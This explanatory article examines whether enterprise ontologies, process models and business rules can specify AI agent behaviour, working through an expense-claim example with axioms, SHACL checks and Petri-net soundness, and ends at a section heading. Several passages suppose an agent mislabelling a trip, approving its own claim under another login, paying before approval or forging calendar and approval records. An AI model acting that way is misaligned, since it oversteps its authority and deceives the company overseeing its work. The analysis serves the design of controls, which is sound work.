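# Enterprise process models and ontologies as specifications of AI agent behaviour

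## Business models, ontologies and the specification problem

An enterprise model describes how an organisation works in a form regular enough for people to analyse or computers to process. Some models list the things and roles an organisation deals with, while others set out the order of its work, its rules, or its goals and computer systems. Researchers, standards bodies and firms have been writing them since the 1980s, mostly to plan software and reorganise work. AI agents, programs in which a language model selects the next action, now do part of an organisation's work, and some researchers and software vendors propose using enterprise models to specify what an agent may do. How well this can work depends on how far an enterprise model specifies the behaviour of whoever acts in the organisation.

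### An expense claim

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) uses travel expense claims as an example. An employee submits a claim and marks it as customer-facing or internal. If it is customer-facing, an expense handler checks the documents and then approves the claim, denies it or sends it back for resubmission. If it is internal, a manager approves or denies it. Suppose the company also has two rules that are not in the paper's example: it pays no claim before someone has approved it, and nobody may approve their own claim.

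Even this small procedure is flawed because, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, it cannot verify how the employee marked the claim. An employee with good receipts and a sceptical manager does better to mark an internal trip as customer-facing, because the handler approves well-documented claims. The claim is then false even though it passes through every required step in the right order.

### What a specification is

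A specification is a statement precise enough that a reader can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. For office work the behaviour is usually a trace, the ordered record of events in one run of a process, so De Giacomo and colleagues treat a specification as a set of admissible traces. Under the rule about payment, the set includes "submit, mark as internal, approve, pay" but not "submit, mark as internal, pay, approve", although both end with a claim that is approved and paid. No trace can be checked against "Treat claims fairly" until someone settles what counts as fair.

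A specification can be precise without formal notation. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (Communications of the ACM), Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, estimated that a couple of prose sentences adequately specify 95% of the code programmers write. He thought the main reason to write a formal specification is that tools can check it for design errors. Tools cannot check whether the specification describes what people want. Lamport once wanted a program to align formulas the way their author intended, which nobody can specify precisely, so he wrote six alignment rules instead. He found the rules much easier to debug than 850 lines of code, but the program still does not always align formulas as intended.

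Putting an ordinary rule into logic can also change its meaning. The software engineer Michael Jackson liked to cite two signs at the foot of an airport escalator, "Shoes must be worn" and "Dogs must be carried". A University of Washington lecture gives the obvious translation, in which everything on the escalator is wearing a pair of shoes and every dog on it is being carried by someone. The first formula implies that the dogs are wearing shoes too. Both formulas also drop the "must", so they describe what is happening on the escalator rather than what the airport wants to happen.

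Jackson and Pamela Zave built a framework for software requirements around that difference in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out its terms for students. Indicative statements describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it; optative statements describe the world as the customer would like the machine to make it. A requirement is optative, and domain knowledge is indicative. Zave and Jackson use "specification" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean an optative statement that engineers can implement directly and that, together with the domain knowledge, guarantees the requirement. Zave has since written that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". In the expense case, the environment means trips and money and has little to do with form fields. The requirement is that the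 company pays only for real business travel. The domain knowledge is the company's assumption that a receipt proves the expense, and the specification is that the system accepts only claims with receipts. If receipts are easy to forge, the system can meet its specification on every claim while the company pays for holidays.

A finer division helps when specifying an agent. A statement about an organisation may describe what exists, lay down what may or must happen, or set out what the organisation wants to achieve. "A trip is customer-facing if the employee met a customer on it" is a description. "Nobody approves their own claim" is a norm, meaning an obligation, prohibition or permission, and it still holds when someone violates it. "Employees get back what they spend on company business" is a goal. None of the three can replace the others. The description does not forbid employees from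 lying about a trip, the goal does not specify who approves claims, and a company could obey the norm by never approving any.

### What the existing models describe

Enterprise architecture is the practice of modelling a whole organisation's goals, processes, data and systems to plan changes to them. Zachman (1987) gave an early version in *A Framework for Information Systems Architecture*, arguing that information systems had become so large and complex that their builders needed a logical scheme for controlling how the parts fit together. TOGAF, a standard method for enterprise architecture, followed in 1995. Its first version grew out of a US Defense Department framework, according to The Open Group's *What is the TOGAF Standard?*. In 1996, the Clinger-Cohen Act required US federal agencies to develop architectures for their information technology. GAO's *Organizational Transformation*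 (2012), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes an architecture as a blueprint of how an organisation operates now, how it intends to operate, and how it plans to get from one to the other. Such a blueprint is most suited to planners and budget officers, and one of its uses is to find agencies paying twice for the same thing.

An enterprise ontology is a formal vocabulary of an organisation's things, roles, relations and actions, with axioms that fix their meaning. The idea of an ontology in computing owes much to Gruber's *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), which defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", that is, of the objects and relations a system presumes to exist. Gruber wanted AI systems built in different languages to share knowledge. In the 1990s the University of Toronto's *TOVE Project* (for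 Toronto Virtual Enterprise) applied the approach to firms, with models meant to cover both "what is and what should be". The Toronto group says its vocabulary covers activities, time, resources, inventory and parts, and that a program can use its axioms to deduce answers to common-sense questions about the firm. Gruber made the more limited claim that systems sharing an ontology commit to using its terms consistently, and held that its axioms need not completely specify what any of them does.

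A business process is a set of coordinated activities that achieve an organisation's goal. A process model is a formal or diagrammatic description of those activities and the orders in which they may occur. The standard diagram language is BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), which an industry group first published in 2004 so that managers, analysts and programmers could all read the same diagrams. In a BPMN diagram of the expense process, rounded boxes stand for activities such as checking documents, and a diamond marks the point where customer-facing and internal claims follow separate paths. Version 2.0, published in January 2011, added rules for executing a diagram, and the language is now also an international standard, ISO 19510. Such diagrams mostly leave out the goal. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that process models reduce goals to designated final states, so the expense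 diagram ends at "approved" or "denied" without showing why the company would want either outcome.

Business rules came out of database work. In 1995 the Business Rules Group, a practitioner body that began as a user-group project in 1989, published an influential definition of a business rule as a statement that defines or constrains some aspect of the business. BRCommunity's *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules* traces the idea from there to a formal standard, the Object Management Group's *Semantics Of Business Vocabulary And Business Rules* (2019), which first appeared in January 2008. The standard is meant to let organisations and software tools exchange vocabularies and rules.

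The people who wrote business rules had already drawn most of the distinctions an agent's designer needs. The standard separates definitional rules, which are true by definition and which nobody can violate, from behavioural rules, which people can break. In *What Is a Business Rule?* (2010), Ross gives the definitional rule that a customer who places more than 12 orders in a calendar year is always a gold customer, and the behavioural rule that a gold customer must have access to the warehouse. A guard who miscounts the orders and turns the customer away has misapplied the first rule and broken the second. Ross also describes a salesman who slips a friend a discount. The rule that price equals unit price times quantity only computes the price, so the firm needs a separate rule to prohibit the discount. The Business Motivation Model, published by the Business Rules Group in 2003, covers goals.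 According to BRCommunity, it separates the ends an enterprise pursues from the means it uses to pursue them, which include rules.

Ross adds a test that comes close to the definition of a specification. A rule is "practicable" if a person who knows it can look at a situation and decide directly whether the business is complying. "Safety is our first concern" fails the test, but a rule that everyone on a construction site must wear a hard hat passes, whether or not a computer can enforce it. The person applying the test must already know what a construction site is.

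All these models were intended for people and conventional software. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026), which proposes a new ontology for agents, notes that earlier ones were designed to integrate data and let systems interoperate, not to constrain AI. Gaps in a model did limited harm because clerks filled them by using common sense and asking colleagues, and conventional programs could follow only the paths that someone had coded.

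### Why "do the task" is not enough

An AI agent here is a language model that chooses and calls tools. The model receives a task and picks an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to pick the next action. This repeats until the model judges the job finished. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by researchers in process management and AI, distinguishes automation, which executes a predefined workflow exactly as specified, from autonomous agents, which choose how to act in pursuit of a goal. The agent therefore has something like the clerk's latitude, but it is an open question how far it shares the clerk's sense of what the company meant.

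In a routine test case from *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in several languages, an administrator at a home-care association in Lyon asks the agent to check Karim's expense claim against the agreed mileage allowance, update the reimbursement tracker and email the treasurer the amount. The agent opens the spreadsheets, finds 112 km at €0.38 per km, and reports €42.56, which is under the monthly cap. The run counts as a success only if the agent also leaves the mileage table and the claim itself unchanged. The request did not include this condition, which any human assistant would have taken for granted, so the test designers had to write it down.

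An agent told to "get this claim paid" in the company with the two extra rules could mark an internal trip as customer-facing. If it has the handler's login as well as the employee's, it could approve the claim it has just submitted, or release the money first and approve the claim afterwards. All of these actions would satisfy the instruction, though a good current model might well avoid them for other reasons.

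Designers of agent systems respond by writing more down. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, one task tells the agent to file a reimbursement claim by following the company's travel guideline step by step. The guideline supplies what the request omits, down to the account code for conference airfare (10120). *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents in separate office roles, puts general rules of conduct in the instructions. The agent must delegate only the part of a task outside its own role, request each approval only once, and stop and report when a mandatory field is missing. It must also act without asking anyone's permission, which suits a test that has to run unattended but would worry most finance departments. Such rules are already a small set of norms in prose, and different employers would need different ones.

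### Five views and what divides them

There are five main views on whether an organisation's models of itself can specify what an AI agent should do there, and on which kind of model is suited to this.

1. Formalise the vocabulary: define the organisation's things, roles and powers so exactly that software can check whether an action makes sense and whether the agent has the authority for it.
2. Let the process model direct the work, and call on the agent only for the step that comes next.
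3. Specify limits instead of steps, using declarative constraints, rules that exclude some traces and leave every other order of events open.
4. Give the agent a goal and a normative frame, the set of norms within which it may choose its own way there.
5. Rely on written policy, including standard operating procedures (written instructions, usually in ordinary language, for routine tasks), and on the model's judgement in applying it.

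Proposals rarely keep to one of these views. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026) starts from the first and gives the ontology authority over both what exists and what is permitted. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes using a single ontology to inform the agent, generate its test scenarios and supply the standard for grading its answers, though its software still builds the scenarios from hand-curated templates. Calvanese and colleagues favour goals within a frame, but they allow that a central purchasing system may itself enforce some norms, such as the rule that two people must approve an order, and leave the agent free elsewhere.

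The views differ on four points of fact and judgement. One is the practical record. Firms have had decades to build formal models of themselves, and if those models seldom matched the work or soon went out of date, an agent that obeys them will follow an inaccurate description of the firm. Another is translation. Most of what an organisation requires of its staff is written in ordinary prose, and a person or a language model has to turn it into formal rules without misreading it.

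Whether agents comply with the procedures they are given is also disputed. An agent may have the right procedure and still skip the document check, and a correct final payment would not reveal the omission. The fourth point of dispute is whether an organisation's rules capture what is acceptable. The employee who relabels an internal trip breaks neither of the company's two rules. A company could also write rules that its agents follow exactly but that its customers, or a court, would find outrageous.

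## Formalising an organisation's vocabulary, roles and authority

In the company with the expense process, a handler may call a claim "approved" once its documents are in order, while a payments clerk takes the word to mean that the claim may be paid. Colleagues can sort this out by talking, but an agent that reads "approved" in a status field has only the word. Supporters of formal vocabularies conclude that a company should define its terms before it writes rules for agents, because a rule about claims and approvers is only as exact as those terms. Uschold and Gruninger (1996) made this argument in *Ontologies*, holding that differences in background, language and tools keep people, organisations and software from communicating, and that an explicit account of a shared understanding would help. Uschold's group in Edinburgh and Gruninger's in Toronto had each built an ontology of the firm.

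### Roles and empowerment in TOVE

Mark Fox, Gruninger and their Toronto colleagues treated an organisation as a set of constraints on the actions of its agents, meaning anyone who acts within it. In TOVE's organisation ontology, agents play roles, and each role has goals and the authority needed to reach them. Empowerment is an agent's right to change the status of something, for instance to commit money or suspend an activity. An agent can also have authority over another agent, which lets it obtain the other's commitment to carry out a task. The group wrote its axioms in first-order logic, which builds statements about things and relations using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

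The Toronto group also needed a way to tell when an ontology was good enough. The method in the University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* starts with scenarios that motivate the ontology and informal "competency questions" it must answer. The modellers then define their terms in logic, restate the questions in those terms, and add axioms that fix what the terms mean. The group considers these questions its own contribution. They set the ontology's scope, since a modeller can leave out anything not needed to answer them. They also test the ontology, which is incomplete for that purpose if the modeller cannot state a question in its terms or the axioms do not settle the answer. For an agent in the expense process, an obvious competency question is "May this agent approve this claim?"

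### Authority without responsibility

The Edinburgh group worked with IBM, Unilever, Lloyd's Register and the software firm Logica. In *The Enterprise Ontology*, Uschold, King and colleagues (1997) defined about a hundred terms, first in careful English and then in a formal language. They used managers' existing words where they could, but left "process" undefined because "it means so many things to so many people". They call a plan or instruction an "activity specification" and describe it as a constraint that selects some activities from all the possible ones, which is close to treating a specification as a set of admissible traces.

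Uschold and colleagues treat authority in a way that suits AI agents surprisingly well. Authority is an actor's right to carry out an activity specification, and capability is the ability to carry it out. They compare the two to "may" and "can". An agent with the handler's password can approve a claim, but someone has to record separately whether it may. An actor can also have the authority to grant authority, which is one kind of delegation. They explicitly allow machines to hold authority, but they expected some roles to remain exclusive to people. Their example was that nobody may hold a machine responsible for anything.

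Under these definitions, a company could give an agent authority to approve claims, but a person would still have to answer for the approvals. The ontology does not specify how that authority and responsibility connect. Uschold and colleagues left users to decide whether a manager delegates the task, the authority or the responsibility, which is the main difficulty for a company that deploys agents. The group also made little progress in using the ontology within software. They reported that its main use was to help people think and agree on terms.

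### Transactions and commitments in DEMO

Jan Dietz's DEMO (Design and Engineering Methodology for Organizations) starts from the commitments people make. Like the Coordinator, a 1980s program for managing office conversations, it is rooted in speech-act theory, the study of how people do things such as promising by speaking. Dietz (2006), in *The Deep Structure of Business Processes*, separates production acts, which bring about goods, services or decisions, from coordination acts, by which people enter into commitments about production. The two combine in a standard pattern called a transaction. One party requests a result, and the other promises it, produces it and states that it is done. The first party then accepts it. The second party can instead decline the request, and the first can reject the result. Each of the four coordination acts (request, promise, state and accept) also has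 its own cancellation pattern. Dietz considers it a law that every transaction in every organisation follows some path through this pattern.

Dietz gives granting an insurance claim as an example of production, and approving an expense claim works the same way. The employee requests a decision, and the handler promises one by taking the claim from the queue. The handler decides and states the decision by changing the claim's status. The employee usually accepts it by not objecting. The handler's request to the finance department for payment then starts a second transaction, enclosed in the first. In DEMO, a business process is a tree of enclosed transactions. Dietz leaves out how people phrase and transmit their requests, as well as work that only produces documents or information. He estimates that each omission cuts the documentation by 70% on average, so together they would leave about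 a tenth of it.

The method is most useful when an act commits the company without anyone noticing. Dietz analyses a well-known reorganisation at Ford, where clerks in accounts payable used to match every purchase order against a receiving document and an invoice. Ford abolished the invoice, and a clerk at the loading dock now checks a database and accepts the goods if they match an open order. Dietz finds the same three transactions before and after the change, and argues that the supplier's shipment has replaced the invoice as its request for payment, while the dock clerk's acceptance counts as Ford's promise to pay. The clerk is therefore using authority that belongs to two other departments, and Dietz recommends that the departments meet regularly to discuss it. An AI agent in the clerk's place would commit the company to payments even if its instructions mentioned only goods.

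DEMO and the Edinburgh Enterprise Ontology disagree about whether an AI agent can hold authority. In DEMO, Dietz defines an actor role as the authority and responsibility to carry out one type of transaction, and he writes that the active elements of an organisation are human beings. An agent could then only be an instrument of whoever fills the role. The Enterprise Ontology's definitions let the agent hold the authority itself. This makes them easier to apply to an agent that handles hundreds of claims without supervision, but DEMO makes a company less likely to forget to name the responsible person. DEMO lets one person fill several actor roles, so the company has to add its own rule against self-approval. It could write that rule in the EE Institute's *DEMO Specification Language 4.7.2* (2022), which bases English-like sentences on first-order logic.

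Enterprise architecture adds breadth but little formal logic. Zachman's framework, in its later form, is a grid that crosses six questions (what, how, where, who, when and why) with the viewpoints of people from executives to builders. An architect can use it to spot gaps, such as no record of who approves claims or why the company wants approvals. ArchiMate, The Open Group's modelling language for enterprise architecture, provides symbols and typed links. An architect can use these to assign an actor to a role and the role to a process, then trace the process to the software and servers that support it, which helps in finding every system an agent could reach. Roles are a weak point, however. *Applying and Extending a Semantic Foundation for Role-Related Concepts* reviews ArchiMate, BPMN and three other approaches for problems in how they define or use roles and actors.

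### May this agent approve this claim?

Two axioms are enough to state who may approve a claim in the example company:

```
(1) Empowered(x, c)  ↔  (CustomerFacing(c) ∧ Handler(x)) ∨ (Internal(c) ∧ Manager(x))
(2) MayApprove(x, c) ↔  Empowered(x, c) ∧ ¬Submitted(x, c)
```

The first means that x is empowered to approve claim c if and only if either the claim is customer-facing and x is a handler, or the claim is internal and x is a manager. The second adds that x may use that power only on claims x did not submit. The double arrow matters because with a one-way "if", a program could prove that handlers may approve claims but could not prove that anyone else may not.

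Suppose that Lena submitted claim 17, that the claim is customer-facing, and that the company has given the handler role to an AI agent, Agent 7. The first axiom implies that Agent 7 is empowered. To use the second axiom, the program must prove that Agent 7 did not submit the claim. If the ontology also states that every claim has exactly one submitter and that Lena and Agent 7 are different individuals, the program can prove this, and the answer to the competency question is yes.

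It is the wrong answer if Agent 7 filled in the form for Lena under her login. The agent would be approving its own work, which the company surely meant to prevent when it ruled that nobody may approve their own claim. While only people submitted claims, nobody had to decide whether "own" referred to the person who gets the money or to the one who wrote the claim. The company can repair the axiom by adding a relation for preparing a claim:

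```
(2′) MayApprove(x, c) ↔ Empowered(x, c) ∧ ¬Submitted(x, c) ∧ ¬Prepared(x, c)
```

If the system records that Agent 7 prepared claim 17, Agent 7 may not approve it. Axiom (2′) still permits approval by a second agent running on the same language model under a different account. An auditor might not, since two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake about the same receipt. The company has to decide whether to allow this, because logic cannot settle it, but a program that has to accept or reject the approval will expose the gap in the rule sooner than a sentence in a staff handbook would.

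### When a record is missing

Suppose Agent 7 opens claim 18, which Omar submitted, and nobody has recorded who prepared it. The axioms imply neither that the agent may approve the claim nor that it may not, but software that controls payments still has to allow or block the approval.

OWL (Web Ontology Language), the usual language for ontologies on the web, is designed around the open-world assumption, under which a statement that is neither recorded nor implied by the records is unknown, not false. This is sensible for data gathered from many places. For example, a directory that lists no phone number for a supplier is poor evidence that the supplier has no phone.

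An OWL reasoner, the program that draws conclusions from an ontology, can miss violations that an audit should catch. If the ontology has an axiom that every paid claim has an approval, and a paid claim has none on record, the reasoner reports no error. It infers that an approval exists but has not been recorded. OWL also does not assume that two names refer to two different things. If the ontology allows only one submitter per claim and the records list both Lena and Omar for claim 19, the reasoner infers that Lena and Omar are the same person, unless someone has stated that they are different.

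Under a closed-world assumption, whatever the records do not contain or imply counts as false. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2017, checks data in roughly this way. An engineer writes a "shape" that requires every paid claim to have at least one approval, and the checking program produces a validation report listing every paid claim that has none. A missing approval record, which OWL treated as unknown, is now a violation. Companies can use both languages on the same data, with OWL deriving which claims are customer-facing and SHACL checking that the required records exist.

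Closed-world checking is cautious about approvals, because a missing approval blocks the payment or raises an alarm, but it is not cautious when applied to axiom (2′). If nobody recorded that Agent 7 prepared claim 18, the program treats the claim as not prepared by Agent 7 and lets the agent's approval through. Conditions that begin with "not" therefore become easier to satisfy as the records become less complete. A safer version of the axiom would require a record that names somebody else as the preparer. A SHACL check also tests only the records, so it reports an unrecorded phone approval as a violation and accepts a false approval that an agent wrote into the database.

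### The commercial revival

Since late 2025 large software companies have been selling ontologies as a foundation for AI agents. Palantir, which sells software for integrating and acting on an organisation's data, makes the product closest to the Edinburgh notion of authority. Its Ontology contains types of object, such as aircraft and flights, links between them, and action types, which define the changes a user may make. Palantir's *Explore other action types* lists what an action can do, including deleting objects, running custom code and calling outside systems. Palantir's *Action types* contrasts the Ontology with "an abstract data model", claiming that it maps each concept to an organisation's actual data and so can power real applications.

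Each action type has conditions that must hold before anyone can submit it. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that wants only flight controllers to change a flight's aircraft, and requires the new aircraft to still be in operation. The software checks that the user belongs to the controllers' group and that the aircraft's operating status is "Yes". An engineer could build "Approve claim" similarly by requiring that the user belongs to the handlers' group, that the claim is customer-facing, and that the user's ID differs from the submitter's. In Palantir's training exercise *Adding Action Security and Submission criteria*, only the person assigned to an alert may act on it.

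Missing information tends to block an action in this system. A condition can test for an empty field, and users fail any condition based on an attribute they cannot access. According to Palantir, every action type needs at least one condition, and by default only its creator may submit it. New object types accept edits only through actions, according to Palantir's *Permissions*, unless someone re-enables forms and direct edits. An agent confined to these routes could not approve its own claim, even if it misread its instructions.

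The protection depends on details that the ontology does not check. Each action type has its own conditions, so a second action type that changes the same status field under looser conditions would bypass those of the first. The settings of an action type do not show the permissions on the objects it edits, and Palantir leaves it to whoever configures the action to get those right. The software tests the account that submits the action, so if an agent files claims as Lena and approves them as the handler, the two IDs differ and the condition is met. According to Palantir's code package, the standard web code for success, 200, means only that the server received and processed the request, so the agent must be programmed to read the validation result to find out whether the approval went through.

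Microsoft's version puts more weight on description. Microsoft released an ontology tool in preview at its Ignite conference in November 2025 as part of Fabric IQ, a layer of business definitions on top of a company's data. An early version of the documentation claimed that agents can move on to "safe, auditable actions" because the ontology contains business rules and constraints. *Microsoft Adopts Ontology-Based IQ Layer for Agentic AI*, by the analyst firm SoftwareReviews, called the layer groundbreaking and said it could make it possible to enforce rules on how agents behave. Microsoft's overview, as published in June 2026, supports these claims with descriptions of features, not with tests of agents.

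These rules also trigger actions when a condition holds, whereas a rule such as "nobody approves their own claim" limits what an agent may do. In a March 2026 example from Microsoft, a retailer writes a rule that sends an email when a freezer stays too warm for too long. That rule neither permits nor forbids anything an agent might do. The June overview assigned an organisation's policies to a separate product, Foundry IQ, which gives agents context from authoritative documents. An agent therefore gets the definition of a claim from the ontology but has to work out who may approve one from prose.

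Microsoft has kept building on both. Fabric IQ became generally available in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026), in which the distributor Sonepar warned that building the ontologies remains an organisational challenge. On 17 November, Kesselman's *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (2026) presented the wider product family as a platform for building trusted agents. The same day, Microsoft's *Foundry IQ* (2026) announced a preview of knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts, to help agents with work such as checking a policy or finding a supplier's contract.

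### Describing what exists and settling what ought to happen

The standard objection to specifying agent behaviour with an ontology is that an ontology describes what exists and leaves open what anyone ought to do. The objection is correct for an ontology that only defines vocabulary.

The objection is weaker against an ontology of roles, because some of the things that exist in an organisation are powers. Boella and van der Torre, in *A Foundational Ontology of Organizations and Roles*, include powers in the structure of an organisation and hold that social concepts such as roles depend on definitions that people collectively accept. On that account, "Agent 7 is a handler" is a fact about the company, much as "this trip cost €300" is, but it also implies a permission. Typed actions enforce that permission in software. Once an engineer has written the conditions on "Approve claim", the agent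 can approve exactly the claims it is permitted to approve.

This reply covers permissions and prohibitions but does little for duties. An agent that approves every well-formed claim without reading it complies with both axioms. Adding a duty as an ordinary axiom does not work well either. If the ontology states that every claim gets a decision within ten days, and one claim is still waiting on the eleventh, the records contradict the axioms, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. SHACL handles a neglected duty better because its shapes are separate from the data, and a failed check just produces a report. But the report comes only after the duty has been neglected, and someone still has to decide what the agent should do about a late claim.

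Typed actions have a drawback too, because software that makes forbidden acts impossible also prevents reasonable exceptions. If the only handler is ill and an employee is €4,000 out of pocket, a human clerk would ring a manager and arrange a solution, while the agent would get a failure message. That may well be the right choice for payments, where a wrong approval is expensive and a delay usually is not. It is harder to defend for the many small office tasks in which exceptions are routine.

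An ontology can do more than a process diagram to catch an employee who marks an internal trip as customer-facing. Axiom (1) refers to customer-facing claims, but the system records only how the employee marked the form, so a careful modeller would represent the two separately. If the ontology linked trips to calendar entries, and those entries to the sales database, a program could list every claim marked customer-facing that has no matching customer meeting. That would catch a lazy false claim, but a determined employee, or an agent with access to the calendar, could add a fake meeting. The company would therefore have to restrict who can write calendar entries as carefully as it restricts who can approve claims.

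## Letting a process model direct the agent

The axioms for Agent 7 determine whether it may approve a claim, but they don't require it to read the receipts first or pass the claim to finance afterwards. Supporters of the second view specify this order in an executable process model. A program called a workflow engine runs the model, tracks each claim, and calls the agent only when a claim reaches a task that needs it. In *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026) have the BPMN model determine when an activity happens and the agent determine how to do it. Most of them work for Semtation, which makes the modelling tool SemTalk.

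Another vendor's page, Trisotech's *Governed Agentic Orchestration*, calls process models "behavioral contracts" and warns that agents become risky when they create workflows and decisions that nobody has reviewed. In its example, an agent may gather information about a case and recommend an action, but a fixed decision service determines eligibility, a BPMN workflow routes the case, and a person handles exceptions. This approach is attractive for a company that already runs its processes on an engine, because it can hand one task to an agent and keep the rest of the process as it is.

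### What a diagram contains

A BPMN diagram of the expense process needs four kinds of symbol. Rounded boxes represent tasks, and circles represent events, such as the arrival of a claim or the end of the process. Diamonds represent gateways, where paths split or meet. An exclusive gateway sends each claim down exactly one path. A parallel gateway, which has a plus sign inside, starts all its outgoing paths at once or waits for all its incoming ones. Lanes are long strips that group the tasks, usually by who does them.

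The engine handles each task according to its type. It assigns a user task to a person, calls another program for a service task, and looks up a decision for a business rule task. A manual task, such as filing the paper receipts, appears in the model only for the reader, because no computer carries it out.

In the Object Management Group's standard *Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) Version 2.0* (2011), lanes only organise and categorise activities. Placing "Check documents" in a handler's lane therefore doesn't by itself give the handler authority over that activity. The standard also leaves organisational models, business rules and strategy out of BPMN's scope, so the company's rule that nobody may approve their own claim has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the ontology.

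### From drawing to execution

BPMN began as a language for drawing processes, and software cannot execute many of the diagrams. Someone who only wants to document a process can write "customer-facing?" next to a decision diamond without defining a condition that software could evaluate. In the 2000s, firms used separate languages for execution. The Business Process Management Initiative, the industry group behind BPMN, had its own, BPML (Business Process Modeling Language), but dropped it after IBM and Microsoft backed a simpler rival, BPEL (Business Process Execution Language). Analysts could then draw a process in BPMN and have it translated into BPEL, which coordinates web services. OMG acknowledged that software handled a complex process written in such a language very well, but that the analysts and managers in charge of the process would struggle to understand it.

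The execution rules in BPMN 2.0 let an engine run the diagrams directly. Users had asked for such rules for years. McCabe (2006), in *fundamental semantic model of token flows*, complained that BPMN was clearly based on some variety of Petri net, a mathematical model of processes, but that the standard never described it. OMG closed the complaint as out of scope for that revision. Dumas, Grosskopf and colleagues, in *Semantics of Standard Process Models with OR-joins*, described the inclusive join as ambiguous. This symbol has to wait for every incoming path that is in use.

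Even the 2011 rules are in prose. OMG says in one chapter of the specification that it has fully formalised them, but in another that it describes them informally, drawing on earlier mathematical research. *BPMN 2.0 execution semantics formalized as graph rewrite rules* (Van Gorp and Dijkman, 2011) provides a formal version that software can run. An ontology of BPMN does not provide formal execution rules. *A formalisation of BPMN in Description Logics* (Ghidini, Rospocher and Serafini, 2021) presents an earlier version of the notation as an OWL ontology with 95 classes, and deliberately leaves out how a process behaves when it runs.

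### Tokens and Petri nets

OMG explains execution with tokens. A start event creates a token, which travels along the arrows until an end event consumes it. The token's position shows how far the run has progressed. Engines do not have to implement tokens, and someone argued on OMG's issue tracker that the standard should therefore define behaviour without them.

Petri nets formalize the idea. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. A marking records how many tokens each place holds at a given point in the run.

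Dijkman, Dumas and Ouyang (2008), in *Semantics and analysis of business process models in BPMN*, translated BPMN into Petri nets so that software could check a diagram before anyone built a system from it. They argued that errors made this early are among the most expensive and the hardest to correct. *Transformation of BPMN Models for Behaviour Analysis* (2007) had taken a similar route. In the basic translation each arrow becomes a place, and the other elements become transitions:

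| BPMN element | Petri net |
|---|---|
| Task | One transition, with a place before it and a place after it |
| Exclusive split | One transition for each outgoing path, all drawing on the same place |
| Exclusive merge | One transition for each incoming path, all feeding the same place |
| Parallel split | A single transition that puts a token on every outgoing path |
| Parallel join | A single transition that needs a token on every incoming path |

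This translation drops the data, so at an exclusive split the checking program has no record of how Lena marked her claim and tries every path.

The main property to check is soundness. Let R be the set of markings that a run can reach from a single token in the start place. A model is sound if it meets three conditions:

```
(1) Option to complete: from every marking in R, the run can still
    put a token in the end place
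(2) Proper completion:  whenever the end place holds a token, it holds
    exactly one, and every other place is empty
(3) No dead activities: for every transition, some marking in R
    allows it to fire
```

Suppose a modeller splits the expense process with an exclusive gateway and brings the two paths back together with a parallel one. To keep the net small, the handler and the manager here can only approve:

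```
submit:            start   → p1
customer-facing:   p1      → p2
internal:          p1      → p3
handler approves:  p2      → p4
manager approves:  p3      → p5
join:              p4 + p5 → p6
pay:               p6      → end
```

A customer-facing claim moves the token from start through p1 and p2 to p4. It stops there because the join also needs a token in p5, and only an internal claim could put one there. An internal claim gets stuck in p5 for the same reason. The run can reach only six markings, so a program can list them all and find that none has a token in the end place. The model therefore fails the first condition. It also fails the third, since "join" and "pay" can never fire, and it meets the second only because nothing ever finishes. The only mistake on the diagram is a plus sign in one diamond, but it would leave every approved claim waiting forever.

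The opposite mistake is to make the split parallel and the merge exclusive. The handler and the manager then both get the claim, both approve it, and each approval sends a token on to "pay". The company pays twice, and the model fails the second condition. Leaving out the merge and drawing both arrows straight into "pay" has the same effect under OMG's rules. People make such mistakes in real company models, and Sousa, Guelfi and Ries report in *A Semantically-Grounded Agentic Framework for Assisting BPMN Model Instance Execution* that language models drawing BPMN also mismatch splits and joins.

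Replacing the parallel join with an exclusive merge makes the example sound. However, a sound model can still have its steps in the wrong order. For example, a model in which a claim is submitted, paid and then approved, in a straight sequence, is sound.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose the company wants fixed rules to decide routine customer-facing claims. It can write them in DMN (Decision Model and Notation), another OMG standard, which keeps the logic of a decision in a table outside the process diagram:

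| Rule | Receipts complete? | Expense type permitted? | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | any | any | send back |
| 2 | yes | no | any | deny |
| 3 | yes | yes | up to €500 | approve |
| 4 | yes | yes | over €500 | ask a handler |

A DMN table has a "hit policy" for cases that match several rows. This one uses "unique", which means no two rows may match the same claim. A program can check this and also look for claims that no row covers. Without the table, the modeller would need a chain of gateways and have to redraw the diagram whenever the company changed the €500 limit.

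Lena's claim 17 is for €300, and Agent 7 now performs the document check. The run goes as follows:

1. The start event creates a token when Lena submits the form.
2. An exclusive gateway reads the field she filled in and sends the token down the customer-facing path.
3. The token reaches "Check documents". The engine calls Agent 7 and waits. The agent records that the receipts are complete, that the company permits this type of expense, and that the amount is €300.
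4. A business rule task applies the table. Rule 3 matches, so the outcome is "approve".
5. A second exclusive gateway reads the outcome and sends the token to "Pay claim", where the engine calls the payment system.
6. The end event consumes the token.

If a receipt had been missing, rule 1 would have sent the token to a task where Lena corrects the form, and then back to the first gateway. The model can be sound even if she and the agent repeat this loop many times, because soundness requires only that the run can finish.

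The diagram prevents the company from paying a claim before approval, since the only arrows into "Pay claim" come from an approval. It does not detect a falsely marked trip, because the first gateway uses only the form.

### An agent as the performer of one task

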